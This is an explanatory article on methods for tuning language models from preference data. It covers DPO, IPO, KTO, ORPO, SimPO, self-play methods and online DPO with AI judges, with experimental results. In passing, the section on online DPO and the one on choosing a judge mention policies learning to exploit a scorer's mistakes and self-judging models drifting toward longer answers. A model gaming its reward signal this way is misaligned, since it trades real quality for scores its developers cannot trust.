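Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, which raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The weight w is larger the more wrongly the policy ranks the pair. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair has a weight of 0.95 if the policy ranks it wrongly by a margin of 3, and 0.05 if the policy ranks it correctly by the same margin.

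When raters disagree, training settles at the same reward gap as it would for a separate reward model. If 73% of verdicts favor C and 27% favor B, the gap stops growing once C's implicit reward leads B's by 1. At that point, each verdict for C has a weight of 0.27 and each verdict for B has a weight of 0.73, so their total effects are equal and opposite. Without the weights, the larger number of verdicts for C would widen the gap indefinitely.

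Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline of that kind, called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones. When asked to summarize Reddit posts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times. DPO's weight does not remove every such risk, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. The chosen answer can therefore become less likely during training, as long as the rejected one falls faster. This is called likelihood displacement.

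The role of β changes too. In PPO, β weights the penalty that the training program applies to each sampled answer for departing from the reference model. In DPO, which samples no answers and never measures the KL divergence, β sets how far probabilities must move to express a given preference. For C's implicit reward to exceed B's by 1, the odds of C against B must rise by a factor of e^(1/β) relative to the reference model. That factor is 2.7 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Lambert points out that the data and β fix DPO's final distance from the reference model in advance, whereas some reinforcement learning runs adjust the penalty during training.

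Rafailov and colleagues also used the derivation to explain why PPO can be unstable. The term β log Z(x) works as a baseline for the rewards of answers to a prompt. PPO has to estimate a baseline with its critic, which can be hard to train. DPO always compares two answers to the same prompt, so it needs no baseline.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks:

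| Task | Model | Preference data | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a film review positively | GPT-2 Large, 774 million parameters | About 150,000 pairs labelled by a sentiment classifier | The same classifier |
| Summarise a Reddit post | GPT-J, 6 billion | The human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues | GPT-4, checked against people |
| Reply to a user's message | Pythia, 2.8 billion | Anthropic's 170,000 dialogues, each ending in a human-labelled pair of replies | GPT-4 |

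The film-review task was the most controlled, because the classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers did 22 training runs with different algorithms and settings. Every 100 steps, they recorded each policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat a version of PPO trained on the classifier's scores instead of those from a learned reward model.

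PPO's reward function was perfect in that last comparison, so its problem there was the optimisation. This supports the claim that DPO is easier to get right. It is weaker evidence of a limit on PPO itself, because a better implementation might have closed the gap, although the researchers did adjust an off-the-shelf PPO program to improve its results.

On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Each figure is the method's best result across sampling temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses each token. DPO's results fell less as the temperature rose, while PPO's could fall to the level of the untuned GPT-J. SFT on the chosen summaries alone barely improved on the starting model, so the rejected summaries must have contributed much of the gain.

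The result of the direct comparison between DPO and PPO depended on the judge's instructions. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked only which summary better covered the important points, and 54% of the time when the prompt also asked for concision. Human volunteers preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The researchers used the second prompt for their main results because it matched people's choices better, and because GPT-4 tended to favour longer, more repetitive summaries with the first. People agreed with one another only 65% of the time on this comparison, so the quality difference was probably modest.

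The two policies then summarised news articles, which neither had trained on. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time. PPO had also trained on Reddit posts that came without comparisons, which raised the worry that DPO would generalise worse. These results were early evidence against that.

The dialogue test provides less evidence about PPO, because the researchers found no prompt or temperature at which a public PPO model outperformed the untuned Pythia. As a rough substitute for PPO, they generated 128 replies to each message from an SFT model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did at least as well without generating 128 replies per message. It was also the only computationally efficient method whose replies GPT-4 preferred to the chosen replies in the dataset.

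Rafailov and colleagues said they had barely tuned DPO's settings. They left open whether the results would hold for models with far more than 6 billion parameters.

### An earlier direct method

DPO was not the first method of its kind. Earlier in May 2023, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, had proposed this loss:

loss = max( 0, δ − log π(y_w | x) + log π(y_l | x) ) − λ log π(y_ref | x)

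The first term raises the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's until it leads by δ, which is set to 1 in the paper. The second term is an ordinary SFT loss on a good answer, y_ref, with weight λ, and keeps the policy near its starting point without needing a frozen copy of the model.

SLiC-HF compares the probabilities of the two answers, whereas DPO compares how far those probabilities have moved from the reference model's. In the toy case, the first term of SLiC-HF pushes C towards being 2.7 times as likely as B, no matter how small the majority of raters who prefer C. DPO's target depends on the size of the majority and on how likely the reference model was to give each answer.

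Zhao and colleagues considered PPO hard to implement and tune correctly, so instead of training their own PPO model, they compared their summaries with those from Stiennon and colleagues' PPO model. Raters preferred the summaries of a 770-million-parameter SLiC-HF model 66% of the time, although the PPO model was about eight times larger. SLiC-HF's summaries were a little longer, but at equal length the two models did about equally well.

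That SLiC-HF model also relied on a separate 11-billion-parameter model, which Zhao and colleagues trained on human comparisons. They used it to rank eight summaries of each post from the SFT model and form new pairs. They also tried training directly on the human comparisons, which is closer to DPO. With the 11-billion-parameter model as judge, the direct version beat human-written summaries 82.9% of the time, against 86.2% for the version with new pairs. However, the direct version's summaries kept getting longer during training, so the researchers had to pick a good point to stop. They suspected this happened because the human comparisons contained other models' summaries.

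Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* calls SLiC-HF the first modern direct method and says a combination of factors kept it from being widely adopted. RRHF and PRO, from the same period, learn from rankings of several answers. RRHF avoids reinforcement learning but still needs a reward model to produce the ranking, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out.

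### Why DPO took months to spread

DPO's code was short and public from the start, yet few notable open models used it before autumn 2023. Lambert recalls that most open models that developers described as aligned had only been through SFT. He attributes the delay to the time it took to find suitable data and settings, especially a very low learning rate, which keeps each update small.

The first widely noticed DPO models, Zephyr and Tülu 2, used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, a 2023 newsletter article by one of Tülu 2's developers, gives the usual default in machine learning as 3 × 10⁻⁴, 600 times higher. But Rafailov and colleagues had already used 10⁻⁶, only twice Zephyr's value, so the learning rate alone is unlikely to explain why Zephyr and Tülu 2 drew wide notice first. The developer suspects that the dataset, UltraFeedback, also played a part.

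UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four language models. GPT-4 rated every answer on criteria such as honesty, helpfulness and whether it followed the instruction. The dataset was also useful for training reward models. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports that one trained on it alone predicted human preferences more accurately than earlier open reward models, by over 6 percentage points on average. GPT-4's ratings therefore contained information about human preferences that developers could use without hiring raters.

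*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), a project at the company Hugging Face, started from Mistral 7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. The team first fine-tuned it on about 200,000 dialogues that GPT-3.5 had generated. For DPO, they used GPT-4's top-rated answer to each UltraFeedback prompt as the chosen answer and picked the rejected answer at random from the other three. They set β to 0.1 and went through the data three times. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors.

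Zephyr, which was trained with DPO, scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to two-turn questions from 1 to 10. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, trained with RLHF on large amounts of human feedback, scored 6.86. On the original AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to compare answers with those of an older OpenAI model and does not correct for length, Zephyr scored 90.6% and Llama 2 Chat 92.7%. These results made DPO attractive, but they do not isolate its effect, because the models also differed in pretraining and data.

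A smaller experiment does isolate it. Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with a single pass over the data at each stage:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on UltraFeedback's top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Training the model to imitate the best answers in UltraFeedback made it worse, while training it to prefer them over weaker answers improved its MT-Bench score. The gain on AlpacaEval was within the margin of error. DPO failed without SFT before it. A model trained this way never learned the chat format and filled its replies with the markers that separate speakers.

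After one pass over the pairs, Zephyr's accuracy on its training data was almost perfect, which is normally a sign of overfitting. Its benchmark scores did not suffer, however, and the best model came from three passes. *RLHF progress* cautions that differences of this size on MT-Bench may be noise. The evaluation is also somewhat circular, since GPT-4 rated the training data and judged both benchmarks. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is biased towards models trained on its output and towards long answers. Zephyr was still much worse than the leading proprietary models at mathematics and coding.

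Tülu 2 settled the question of size that the DPO paper had left open. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, applied Zephyr's settings to Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and found, to their surprise, that training was stable at every size. They completed the 70-billion-parameter run in about seven days. It worked at the first attempt, according to Interconnects. Scores before and after DPO were:

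| Benchmark | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |

DPO made the models much better at open-ended requests, at least as judged by GPT-4, and barely changed their knowledge. The loss on questions in several languages resembles the alignment tax in InstructGPT, and it grew with model size. Longer answers explain some of the AlpacaEval gain, but probably not most of it. The 7-billion-parameter model's answers grew by about 15%, to roughly half the length of Zephyr's, and its MT-Bench score did not improve (6.30 before DPO and 6.27 after). The two larger models' scores improved clearly.

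Low learning rates have remained standard. *Tulu 3* (2024) tested several for its 70-billion-parameter model and chose 2 × 10⁻⁷. Researchers still study how to choose DPO's hyperparameters. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) varies the learning rate and β together on Qwen3 and Llama models, with a separate search range for each model.

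## The case for changing the direct loss

DPO's derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Its loss needs preference pairs, a frozen reference model and, in practice, an SFT stage beforehand. Among DPO's variants, IPO drops the Bradley–Terry assumption, KTO the pairs, ORPO the separate SFT stage and SimPO the reference model. In their survey of DPO, Liu and colleagues sort the many other variants by what they change: the data, the way training proceeds, the constraint that keeps the policy near the reference model, or a property of the trained model such as the length of its answers.

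### IPO and unanimous labels

In the toy case, DPO stops widening the gap between C and B because the 27% of verdicts for B counteract the verdicts for C. Most pairs in a real dataset have only one label, so the observed preference rate is 100%, which the Bradley–Terry formula gives only if the reward gap is infinite.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty restrains the best policy less as a preference gets closer to certainty. At 100%, the best policy never gives the rejected answer, whatever the value of β. A few more labels per pair would not remove the problem, because if 80% of people prefer one answer, three raters will still be unanimous about half the time.

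Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses a squared error:

loss = ( h − 1/(2τ) )²

h = log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

Here h is DPO's implicit reward gap before multiplication by β, and the parameter τ replaces β. Training moves h towards 1/(2τ). If h overshoots, the loss rises and the next updates reduce h. DPO's loss, by contrast, keeps falling as h grows.

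Suppose the dataset contains only two answers to a prompt, with many labels. The table shows the value of h that minimises each loss when β and τ are both 0.1:

| Share of labels for the preferred answer | Best h under DPO | Best h under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, a gap of 5 makes the preferred answer 99.3% likely. Raising τ to 1 reduces the gap to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. Under DPO, unanimous labels push the probability towards 100% at either setting.

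IPO comes from a more general objective, in which the policy maximises some function of the probability p that its answer beats one from the model that produced the data, minus the KL penalty. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO correspond to the function log( p / (1 − p) ). Under that function, raising p from 99% to 99.6% adds about as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to 73%. IPO uses p itself, which can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some weight. Its derivation also doesn't assume Bradley–Terry.

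RLHF has the same flaw in theory, since its reward model also trains on single labels. Azar and colleagues argue that it suffers less in practice because the reward model underfits, so its scores stay finite and limit how strongly the policy is pushed. If they are right, DPO lost a useful regulariser when it removed the separate reward model.

The experiments in the IPO paper used toy problems with three or four possible answers and no language model. With three answers and one comparison of each pair, DPO converged on the single winning answer at every setting of τ, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy when τ was large. DPO also assigned zero probability to an answer that had never won a comparison. Such answers are much more common in real data, where most answers appear only once.

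The mathematics is sound, but the toy runs lasted 18,000 steps on three comparisons. Language model training usually stops after one to three passes over the data at a very low learning rate, long before any gap becomes infinite. Zephyr reached near-perfect accuracy on its training pairs with no visible harm to its benchmark scores, which suggests the problem can be mild in practice.

### Preference as a game

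IPO doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, but it still scores each answer by how often it beats a fixed opponent. Another group of methods lets the opponent change and aims to handle cyclic preferences, such as when A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of cyclic preferences with three equal groups of raters. Suppose the answers are brief, detailed and friendly. One group prefers detailed to brief, another prefers brief to friendly, and the last prefers friendly to detailed. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. Across all raters, the detailed answer beats the brief one with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. Brief beats friendly and friendly beats detailed with the same probability.

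The population's preferences are circular, even though no individual's are. To represent them, a reward function would need r(detailed) > r(brief) > r(friendly) > r(detailed), which is impossible. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for comparisons that actually split two to one. If one group is slightly smaller than the others, the scores differ slightly, and a policy that maximises reward alone gives one answer every time. A KL penalty would soften this, because a tiny gain in reward would not outweigh the penalty for moving far from the reference model.

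Munos and colleagues look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other policy:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

In the example, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. This policy wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent, whereas a policy that always gives the brief answer loses two thirds of the time to one that always gives the detailed answer.

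Training two models against each other takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that one model playing against itself is enough, because the game is symmetric. The policy generates several answers, a judge compares every pair, and each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. When some reward function explains the preferences, this procedure leads to the best policy under that function, so in theory nothing is lost by also allowing preferences that no reward function explains. The tests used simulated control tasks, not language models.

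Munos and colleagues trained language models to summarise text. They used a preference model that compares two answers directly, and the policy's opponent during training was a blend of the policy and the reference model. With PaLM 2, a large Google model, as the judge, their best policy beat an RLHF baseline 60% of the time. A policy trained only against the fixed SFT model lost to the same baseline 85% of the time, which suggests that the choice of opponent matters a great deal. Munos and colleagues warned that the comparison doesn't prove their approach is better, because the preference model and the baseline's reward model may have differed in quality.

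The version closest to DPO is SPPO, which Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, trained in rounds. At the start of each round, the current policy, π_t, generates several answers per prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each would beat the others. Training then minimises

loss = ( log( π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ) − η · ( P(y beats π_t) − 1/2 ) )²

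where η sets the size of the step. An answer that wins 90% of its comparisons should gain 0.4η in log-probability, and one that wins half should not change. Each answer therefore has its own target. DPO and IPO control only the gap between two answers, which leaves room for likelihood displacement.

SPPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score of Mistral-7B-Instruct by more than 11 points, to 28.5%, using about 60,000 prompts and PairRM, a judge with only 0.4 billion parameters. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reached 38.8%. Wu and colleagues report that SPPO also outperformed iterative versions of DPO and IPO.

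These methods lose much of DPO's computational efficiency because they need new answers during training and a separate model to judge them. They are also closely related to IPO. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), minimising IPO's loss on freshly sampled pairs is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium through self-play. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a possible instability in that procedure and proposed a stabilised version, Nash Prox. *S-SPPO* (2026) adjusts SPPO's targets according to how similar in meaning the winning and losing answers are.

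It is less clear how often real preferences form cycles. Psychologists have long debated whether individuals have cyclic preferences. Wu and colleagues cite Munos and colleagues' finding that a model given both answers predicts preferences more accurately than a Bradley–Terry reward model, but the improvement could also come simply from comparing the two texts directly.

### KTO and single labels

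A company with a deployed chatbot may have few preference pairs but many thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each click judges one answer, usually with no second answer to the same prompt to pair it with. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed the KTO loss for this kind of data, which they describe as cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant than comparisons.

KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists who developed prospect theory. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. Each additional unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, and losses matter more than gains. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments with monetary gambles, a loss typically counted about 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

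KTO treats the log-ratio of policy to reference probability as the outcome and applies an S-shaped value function to it:

r = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

value of a good answer = λ_D · σ( β(r − z₀) )

value of a bad answer = λ_U · σ( β(z₀ − r) )

The loss is λ_D minus the value for a desirable answer, and λ_U minus the value for an undesirable one. Training therefore makes desirable answers more likely and undesirable answers less likely, relative to the reference point z₀. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of answer counts, and both are 1 by default.

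The reference point, z₀, is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, or the average log-ratio of the policy's own answers. Suppose β is 0.1, a well-liked answer has a log-ratio of 10, and z₀ is 4. The answer's value is σ(0.6) ≈ 0.65. If training raises its log-ratio to 13 but also raises the average to 7, its value is still 0.65. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this pushes the model to learn what is specifically good about an answer. The pressure is indirect, because the training program treats z₀ as a constant when it computes each update. Still, removing z₀ lowered the score on GSM8k, the school mathematics benchmark, by 4.0 points.

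Calculating z₀ exactly would require sampling from the policy, which is slow. KTO estimates it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averaging the log-ratios, and replacing the average with zero if it is negative. The estimate is biased but doesn't require sampling new answers.

KTO's S-shaped loss gives little weight to examples that the model gets badly wrong, while DPO gives them the most. DPO's weight is 0.95 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by a margin of 3. KTO's weight for a good answer with β(r − z₀) = −3 is only 0.05, compared with 0.25 at the reference point. This helps when the label is wrong, for instance because someone clicked the wrong button, but it also means that KTO learns too little from correctly labelled examples that are just difficult. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting and suggest a lower β and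 more passes over the data.

They also argue that when raters disagree and the reference model strongly favours the less popular answer, DPO's best policy may still give that answer more often. But the KL penalty is meant to have this effect. In the toy case at β = 1, the exact solution to the RLHF objective also gives B more often than C. At β = 0.1 and a 60–40 split, the reference model would have to favour the minority's answer by a factor of about 58 for this to happen.

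Their experiments mostly used ordinary preference data, with each pair split into one good and one bad example. On Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, SFT followed by KTO was competitive with SFT followed by DPO, with GPT-4 as judge. Starting from Zephyr's SFT model and training for one pass over UltraFeedback, they obtained these scores:

| Training | GSM8k | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | MMLU (knowledge) |
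|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 |
| SFT, then DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 |
| SFT, then KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 |
| SFT, then KTO with one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 |

The last row matters most for a developer with only clicks, because it uses only one answer per prompt and half the data. In another test, the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and raised λ_D to about 13 to compensate. Llama-7B trained this way still did better than Llama-7B trained with DPO on the full data. They recommend choosing the weights so that the good examples' total weight is 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic answers, they suggest giving the bad examples more total weight.

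Those examples still came from curated datasets. A real user's thumbs-down can mean either that the answer was poor or that the question had no satisfying answer. Comparing two answers to the same prompt avoids this ambiguity because the prompt's difficulty is the same for both. Developers have also applied KTO beyond user feedback. For example, *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

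### ORPO and the SFT stage

SFT before DPO can make rejected answers more likely along with the chosen ones. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the chosen answers from Anthropic's dialogue data and measured the probability of both chosen and rejected answers. Both rose, and some rejected answers ended up more likely than the chosen ones. Chosen and rejected answers share a format, a topic and much of their vocabulary, and the SFT loss has no term that lowers the rejected answer's probability.

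ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimisation, adds that term and does everything in one stage:

loss = SFT loss on y_w − λ · log σ( log( odds(y_w) / odds(y_l) ) )

odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y))

P(y) is the answer's typical per-token probability, the exponential of its average log-probability. Suppose P is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one. The odds are 1 and 0.67, so their ratio is 1.5 and the preference term is −log 0.6 = 0.51. The SFT loss per token is −log 0.5 = 0.69. With λ = 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral 7B, the preference term adds only 0.05 to the loss. ORPO is therefore mostly SFT with a mild penalty on rejected answers. It has no reference model, and the SFT term keeps the policy producing sensible text.

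Hong and colleagues trained three pretrained models on UltraFeedback alone:

| Model | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B), SFT then DPO | 50.6% | 0.8% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B), ORPO | 71.8% | 6.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat (13B), Meta's RLHF | 81.1% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7B), ORPO | 81.3% | 9.4% |
| Zephyr (7B), SFT then DPO | 90.6% | 11.0% |
| Mistral (7B), ORPO | 91.4% | 12.2% |

The Mistral result is impressive for a single training stage, but the ORPO model's lead over Zephyr is about as large as the margin of error, and the model was trained on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. With the original version, ORPO training gave an AlpacaEval 2 score of 11.3%.

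Hong and colleagues tried SFT followed by DPO on Llama 2 7B, got a model whose outputs they could not evaluate, and took this as support for ORPO. But DPO had trained stably on the same model for Tülu 2, so the failure probably came from the settings or the data and is weak evidence against DPO itself.

### SimPO and the reference model

DPO's implicit reward depends on the reference model, which isn't used when the trained model generates text. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that this reward often disagrees with the policy's own probabilities. In almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO model's implicit reward ranked correctly, the chosen answer had a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one.

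Their loss, simple preference optimisation, uses that average directly:

loss = −log σ( (β / |y_w|) · log π(y_w | x) − (β / |y_l|) · log π(y_l | x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and γ is the margin by which the chosen answer should lead. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the predicted probability of the preference passes 50% only when the chosen answer's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's by 0.5. Its tokens are then typically 1.65 times as likely as the rejected answer's. Unlike IPO's loss, this loss continues to fall after the lead passes its target.

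The two rewards can rank the same pair in opposite orders. Consider a long answer and a short one, with β = 0.1 for DPO and β = 2 for SimPO:

| | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 | 20 |
| Log-probability, policy | −100 | −16 |
| Log-probability, reference model | −110 | −20 |
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 |
| Average log-probability | −1.0 | −0.8 |
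| SimPO's reward | −2.0 | −1.6 |

DPO ranks the long answer higher. Its log-probability has risen by 0.1 per token, half as much as the short answer's, but it has five times as many tokens. SimPO ranks the short answer higher because its tokens are more probable on average. If the rater chose the long answer, DPO already ranks the pair correctly, and its loss is 0.44. SimPO scores the long answer 0.4 below the short one, and its target is 1 above, so its loss is 1.62 and the next update is much stronger.

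Meng and colleagues' claim that the average log-probability matches what guides generation is only roughly true. Beam search keeps several candidate answers and commonly ranks them by this average, but ordinary sampling picks one token at a time and never computes it.

A separate reason for averaging is that total log-probability falls with length, so a loss based on totals would have to inflate the probability of long chosen answers to rank them first. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, the model wrote long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score on Mistral 7B fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. Setting the margin γ to zero instead lowered the score to 16.8%, still above DPO's 15.1%. Larger margins made the model better at ranking held-out pairs, but beyond some point its answers got worse.

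SimPO has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point. In the experiments, a low learning rate and varied data kept the KL divergence small, but Meng and colleagues concede that the model could in principle reach a low loss while its answers get worse.

Their best model, trained from Google's Gemma 2 9B, scored 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2, up from 51.1% before training. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, it rose from 36th place to 25th and ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as of September 2024. The votes are valuable evidence because they don't depend on a model judge. But a stronger reward model had labelled the training pairs for this run, so the gains cannot be attributed to the loss function alone.

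### The authors' own comparisons

Meng and colleagues also ran the largest comparison among these papers, tuning each method's settings. The base models went through SFT on public data and then trained on UltraFeedback's pairs. The instruct models, which their developers had already fine-tuned, trained on pairs of their own answers that PairRM had scored. These are the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores:

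| Method | Mistral 7B base | Mistral 7B instruct | Llama 3 8B base | Llama 3 8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO comes first in every column, as expected in the paper that introduced it. DPO beats IPO, KTO and ORPO in every column, which is more informative because Meng and colleagues had no stake in DPO's success. They also remark that many variants show no advantage over it. The ranking depends partly on the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, IPO beat DPO with the Llama base model, and a method called CPO narrowly beat SimPO with the Mistral instruct model, though CPO's answers were about 50% longer.

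KTO's own paper reports the opposite order for KTO and DPO, and tuning is one possible reason. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran most of their experiments with DPO's default learning rate for every method, although they found KTO works best at a rate 2 to 10 times higher. This probably put their own method at a disadvantage. The benchmarks also differ, as KTO's largest gain was in school mathematics, which AlpacaEval 2 barely tests.

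Results from different papers suggest that careful tuning can matter as much as the loss. Meng and colleagues' tuned DPO baseline and SPPO both started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used UltraFeedback prompts with PairRM as the scorer. SPPO generated new answers in each round and reached 38.8%, while the DPO baseline reached 40.3% with a single batch of generated answers. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, SPPO scored higher, 28.5% to 26.8%. Each team evaluated its own method, so independent comparisons are a better guide to which loss scores highest.

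The practical requirements are easier to establish:

| Method | Needs pairs? | Needs a reference model? | Needs SFT first? | Settings in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | β |
| IPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | τ, in place of β |
| SPPO | No, but needs several new answers per prompt and a preference model | Yes, the policy from the start of each round | Yes | η, plus the number of answers and rounds |
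| KTO | No, one label per answer is enough | Yes; it works without one, but less well | Not for Llama models with 13 billion parameters or more | β, λ_D, λ_U |
| ORPO | Yes | No | No, though Meng and colleagues got better results with it | λ |
| SimPO | Yes | No | Yes | β, γ |

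## The case for fresh samples with simpler algorithms than PPO

Most variants of DPO change the loss but still train on answers collected in advance. Some researchers think this old data is a bigger problem than the loss. They want to keep PPO's practice of sampling answers from the current policy and drop most of the rest of the algorithm. Some of them use the DPO loss and generate new preference pairs as the policy changes. Others keep reinforcement learning but drop the critic, as in REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO.

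### DPO with new pairs

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, point out that an offline dataset can mismatch the policy in two ways. Its answers often come from a different model, so there may be a gap before training begins, and the gap then widens as training changes the policy. The remedy is a loop:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy.
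2. Score them with a reward model, or ask a language model to judge them.
3. Pair the best answer with the worst.
4. Update the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.
5. Go back to step 1 with the updated policy.

Sampling more than two answers helps find good ones. For the question about the blue sky, four draws from the reference model include the best answer 34% of the time, compared with 19% for two.

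Iterative DPO runs the loop a few times with many prompts in each round, while online DPO runs it at every update. Developers must also choose a reference model. Guo and colleagues kept the SFT model throughout, which restrains how far the policy moves from it over the whole of training. SPPO switches to the latest policy at the start of each round, so the restraint applies only to movement within that round.

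In Guo and colleagues' version, online AI feedback, the policy writes two answers to each prompt and a larger model, PaLM 2-L, picks the better one. Because model judges can favour an answer for its position, PaLM 2-L judges each pair in both orders and the program averages the results. The DPO update then treats the two answers as fixed data, ignoring how changes to the policy's parameters also change which answers it is likely to sample. This keeps the update as simple as in offline DPO.

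Human raters could not label fresh samples fast enough for online training. In Guo and colleagues' runs, the policy's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 updates, or about 256,000 samples. When a language model did the labelling instead, people preferred the online versions of DPO, IPO and SLiC to the offline versions about 66% of the time.

The loop generates answers during training and scores them automatically, restoring two parts of RLHF that DPO had removed. This brings back the risk of over-optimisation, since the policy can again learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. The loop still does not use a critic, token-by-token advantages or PPO's clipping.

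Generating answers also takes a lot of computation. Some developers reduce the computation needed for training by keeping only the pairs with the largest gap in reward, but by then they have already generated answers to every prompt. The policy also learns little from a pair with a large gap if it already strongly favours the better answer. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) select prompts before generating most of the answers. They use the policy's probabilities to estimate which pairs would change it most. This cut the total computation to about a third for three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, without making the training less effective.

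### Choosing the judge

The policy can also judge its own answers, a method Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024 as self-rewarding language models. Since judging is often easier than writing, a model may recognise a better answer than the one it usually gives. However, the judge then has to be the same size as the policy, and nothing outside the model corrects its biases. A model that rates longer answers higher regardless of quality would learn to write longer answers.

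Guo and colleagues tested how much the judge's size matters. They trained a PaLM 2-XS policy to summarise Reddit posts, with judges of three sizes, and a different model, Gemini Pro, compared the results:

| Judge during training | Win rate against the SFT model | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS (the policy's size) | 82% | 50% |
| PaLM 2-S | 87% | 64% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95% | 87% |

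The top row comes closest to self-rewarding, although the judge was a separate model that did not change during training. This result suggests that a policy can improve a good deal without a stronger judge, and much more with one.

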